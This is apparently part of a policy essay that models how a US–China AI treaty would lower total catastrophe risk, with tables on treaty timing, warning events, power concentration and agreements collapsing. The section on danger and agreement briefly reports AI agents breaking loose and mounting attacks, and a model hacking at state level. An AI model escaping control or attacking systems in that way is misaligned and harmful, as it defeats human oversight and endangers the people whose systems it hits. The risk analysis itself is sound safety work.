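A regime cannot reduce total catastrophe risk by a larger proportion than its probability of existing. If a regime would eliminate all the risk but has a 16% chance of existing, it lowers the 41.0% total by 16%, or 6.6 points. Halving the total would require a regime with at least a 50% chance of existing, and no current forecast of a US–China treaty before 2035 is close to that.

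Small changes in the risk from each route can affect the total about as much as the chance of a regime does. If each route had an 8% chance instead of 10%, the total without any regime would be 34.1%, slightly less than the total with 10% routes and a 16% chance of a perfect regime. Studying the routes may therefore improve an estimate of total risk more than refining the treaty forecast would.

The common defeater, a regime that closes every route to catastrophe, matters more when there are many routes. If twenty independent routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total risk is 87.8%, and with enough routes it approaches certainty. But if there is a 16% chance of such a regime, the total cannot exceed 84%, however many routes there are. Soares's concession about competence has the same mathematical form.

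### When the forecasts already include a regime

The 34.4% figure is right only if each 10% is the risk without a regime. Forecasters usually give an overall estimate of a danger instead, which already accounts for the chance that governments will prevent it. Reducing that estimate because of a possible treaty counts the treaty twice.

In his fourth step, for example, Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that power-seeking AI would not do a trillion dollars of damage, partly because he expected earlier warnings and thought that regulation and market pressure would encourage caution. He also wrote that he was pessimistic about international coordination, which kept the 35% from being higher. A reader who multiplied his 5% by 0.84 to allow for a treaty would be adjusting for something he had already considered. The same applies to the LEAP panel's catastrophe forecasts.

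The total still needs some correction, because a regime would lower the risk from every route at once. If each 10% estimate already includes the chance of a regime, and a perfect regime has a 16% chance, the risk from each route without the regime must be 10% ÷ 0.84 = 11.9%. The total is then 0.84 × (1 − 0.881⁵) = 39.4%.

| Chance of a perfect regime | If each 10% assumes no regime | If each 10% already allows for one |
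| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| 5% | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| 16% | 34.4% | 39.4% |
| 35% | 26.6% | 36.8% |

Treating a regime with a 16% chance as a shared cause lowers the total from 41.0% to 39.4%, although no single route becomes less dangerous. All the danger is now in the futures without a regime, so catastrophes overlap more often and fewer futures contain at least one. The mistaken second discount lowers the total by 6.6 points instead of 1.6.

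A few estimates do assume inaction. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the chance of an AI takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. It is reasonable to lower this figure to account for the chance that somebody acts. But the condition depends on what companies do, and they could take proactive steps without a treaty or might evade a treaty that required them.

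Researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT also asked experts to assume inaction, in an anonymous survey with three rounds. *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken* quotes one of the researchers, Peter Slattery, as saying that treaties and other collective measures may become necessary. Such a survey can help justify a treaty, but its figures would overstate the risk if quoted as a forecast of what will happen.

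### A regime that arrives too late

A coordination regime can prevent a catastrophe only if it is working before the danger arrives. Most treaty forecasts have a deadline of 2030 or later, but some forecasters now expect the critical period to begin much sooner.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. By their definition, an AI company with such a system would rather dismiss all its human researchers than replace its AIs with the best human team in the world. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

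This was a large revision. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had put a 50% chance on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

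They then estimated the arrival date in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI systems' research judgement gave July or September 2027, and one based on how much of Anthropic's research AI could automate gave late 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match the slower progress of May 2026.

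Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz collected other forecasters' reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) and found many sceptics, as well as people who had shortened their forecasts.

If the AI Futures Project is right, a treaty is very unlikely to come in time. At the yearly rates calculated from past treaties, states have about a 7% chance of signing any comparable agreement by the end of 2027, and about a 2% chance of signing one as strict as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ratification would take longer. If we use 2% as the chance of a perfect regime, the total catastrophe risk is 40.1%, less than one percentage point below the figure with no regime.

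A regime that starts after a superhuman AI researcher exists would still reduce the risk, because some of the danger would come years later. Suppose half of each route's 10% risk falls before the regime begins and half after. A perfect regime then leaves 5% on each route, the same as one that started on time but removed only half the risk. With a 16% chance of a perfect but late regime, the total risk of catastrophe is 38.0%. The delay matters most for a takeover, which could follow soon after AI research is automated, and less for dangers spread over several decades.

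The 2027 date also assumes no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause first and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards. Companies can stop a training run much faster than the Senate can ratify a treaty, so a pause might give diplomats years more to negotiate. But nearly every leading company would have to join, and the pause would have to last until governments could replace it. Lifland and colleagues also expect China to be able to steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. That is another reason to act quickly, because after such a theft an agreement would have to restrain systems that the United States and China already had.

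### When danger makes agreement more likely

So far the calculations have assumed that a regime is as likely in dangerous futures as in safe ones. Warning events could make one more likely in dangerous futures. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, lists the year's warning events, from Anthropic's discovery that Mythos could hack at the level of a state to the summer's attacks by OpenAI's agents, which had first broken loose in May. These events suggested that AI was harder to control than people had hoped, and they preceded the September appeals for pacing and the US–China dialogue.

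Kokotajlo's group built a scenario around this connection. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, repeated shocks like the release of Mythos persuade the US president to propose a joint regime to China, which accepts because it has similar fears. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that the story assumes the United States acts wisely, though the group tried to make China's behaviour believable. The scenario is therefore better evidence about how China might respond to an offer than about whether the United States will make one.

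To see how much the connection matters, suppose that calm and alarming futures are equally likely, and that each of the five routes has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe in a calm future and a 15% chance in an alarming one. The average is still 10%. Without a regime, the total risk is 39.1% instead of 41.0%, because the routes now tend to be dangerous in the same futures. In every row, the regime works perfectly and has an average 16% chance of being established.

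| Relation between danger and agreement | Regime in a calm future | Regime in an alarming future | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | 16% | 32.9% |
| Danger encourages agreement | 6% | 26% | 31.2% |
| Danger discourages agreement | 26% | 6% | 34.5% |

A binding regime reduces total risk more if it tends to appear in the futures where AI is most dangerous. But danger can also discourage agreement, since a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may race harder. Some of the incidents of 2026 could lead to either response, because an AI that can break into foreign networks frightens governments, but their intelligence agencies would also like to have one.

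Some also doubt that alarm leads to sensible policy. In *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson wrote that when everyone starts talking about an issue, the chance of rational decisions usually falls to zero, and gave the September calls for pacing as an example. Soares expects companies and governments to keep deploying risky systems even after a serious warning, and notes that COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thinks that few AI systems will be capable enough to do trillions of dollars of damage but too weak to wipe out humanity, so the most persuasive warning may never come.

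### A route that a regime would close and one that it might widen

A takeover by misaligned AI is the clearest example of a route to catastrophe that a strong regime would address, because it requires continued frontier development, which a verified limit would delay or prevent. In *Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it in their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, the United States and China ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly build better versions of themselves. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment, but the economy still roughly doubles every year. A regime aimed at preventing takeover can therefore still allow a great deal of disruption.

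Concentration of power is a separate risk, because a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a country even if every AI followed orders. A regime that restricts frontier models to a few approved laboratories or government agencies might make this easier, because nobody else would have comparable systems to resist with. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a conflict between control and distribution. Fear of misuse or takeover is a reason to restrict models and research, but fear of concentrated power is a reason to spread access and require governments and companies to disclose how they use AI.

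Slower AI progress could still reduce the risk from this route. If progress is rapid, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. With no assumption about speed, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian states in that group to stay about the same. A coordination regime might help democracies by giving their institutions time to adapt, but it might also harm them by reducing the number of people with access to the best systems. Which effect was larger would depend on the regime's design.

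With a 16% chance of a regime, the totals for different degrees of coverage are as follows.

| What the regime does to the five routes | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
| Closes all five | 34.4% |
| Closes four and leaves one at 10% | 36.0% |
| Closes four and raises one to 20% | 37.6% |
| Closes one and leaves four at 10% | 39.9% |

The second-to-last row could represent a treaty that prevents takeovers, misuse and war but doubles the risk from concentrated power. Such a treaty would still be about half as valuable as a regime that closed all five routes. A treaty that dealt only with takeover would lower the total by about one point, but that figure assumes all five routes are equally probable. Anyone who thinks takeover accounts for most of the danger should expect a much larger benefit.

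### Agreements that break down

The formula also assumes that a regime lasts. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a failed slowdown could be worse than none, because the capacity for very fast progress accumulates while governments hold AI back. If the agreement then collapses, one project might reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive advantage. Each side would know this and might be tempted to break the agreement first.

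How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. If extinction is already 99% likely, a faster race can hardly make things worse. Forethought is more concerned about the case where the risk of extinction was only 10% and limits on computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion anyway.

If the collapse of an agreement raises the risk of takeover from 10% to 40% and the other four routes return to 10%, the total risk across the five routes is 60.6%. With a 16% chance that the agreement starts and a 30% chance that it then collapses, the overall risk is 37.3%, compared with 34.4% if it never collapses. The agreement increases overall risk only if its chance of collapse is above 68%.

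The assumed 40% may be too high, since researchers would have had extra years to learn how to align AI before the race resumed. How they used those years would matter as much as the number of years. Verification also makes collapse less likely, because inspections reassure each government that its rival has not secretly resumed the race first, which removes the main reason to defect.

### Slow progress as a stand-in for a regime

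The least certain number in the formula is *e*, the share of the risk that a regime would remove. No panel has forecast it directly. The closest substitute comes from the LEAP survey, in which the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. By those estimates, a regime that changed progress from rapid to slow would remove 80% of the risk. With a 16% chance of such a regime, the five-route total would be 35.9%.

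This is partly justified, because optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, and a regime would provide time. But the comparison assumes that progress would certainly be rapid without a regime. If rapid progress has only a 30% chance, the average risk without a regime is 4.4%, and reducing it to 2% removes 55% of it. The total is then 37.7%.

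The slow world in the survey also differs from a world under a treaty. Progress might be slow there because AI turned out to be hard to improve, in which case nobody could speed it up by cheating. Under a treaty, the chips and the knowledge might already exist, and safety would depend on inspectors. But governments that had agreed on a strong regime would probably handle other dangers better than those in an average slow world. The survey's definition of a catastrophe also excludes a bloodless seizure of power.

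Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated something closer to *e*, though only for takeover. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he puts the risk at 7% if strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes an effort. Taken at face value, these figures imply that cooperation removes 91% of the risk.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of a treaty, because governments and companies could still try to reduce the risk without one. In Greenblatt's intermediate plans, the US government secures one to three years for safety work, or the leading company uses a lead of a few months. If the average risk without international cooperation were 35%, a regime that reduced it to 7% would remove 80% of the risk. If the average were 20%, reducing it to 7% would remove 65%. Greenblatt concludes that people should focus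 mainly on the plans that depend on AI companies and their staff, which need much less political will than a treaty.
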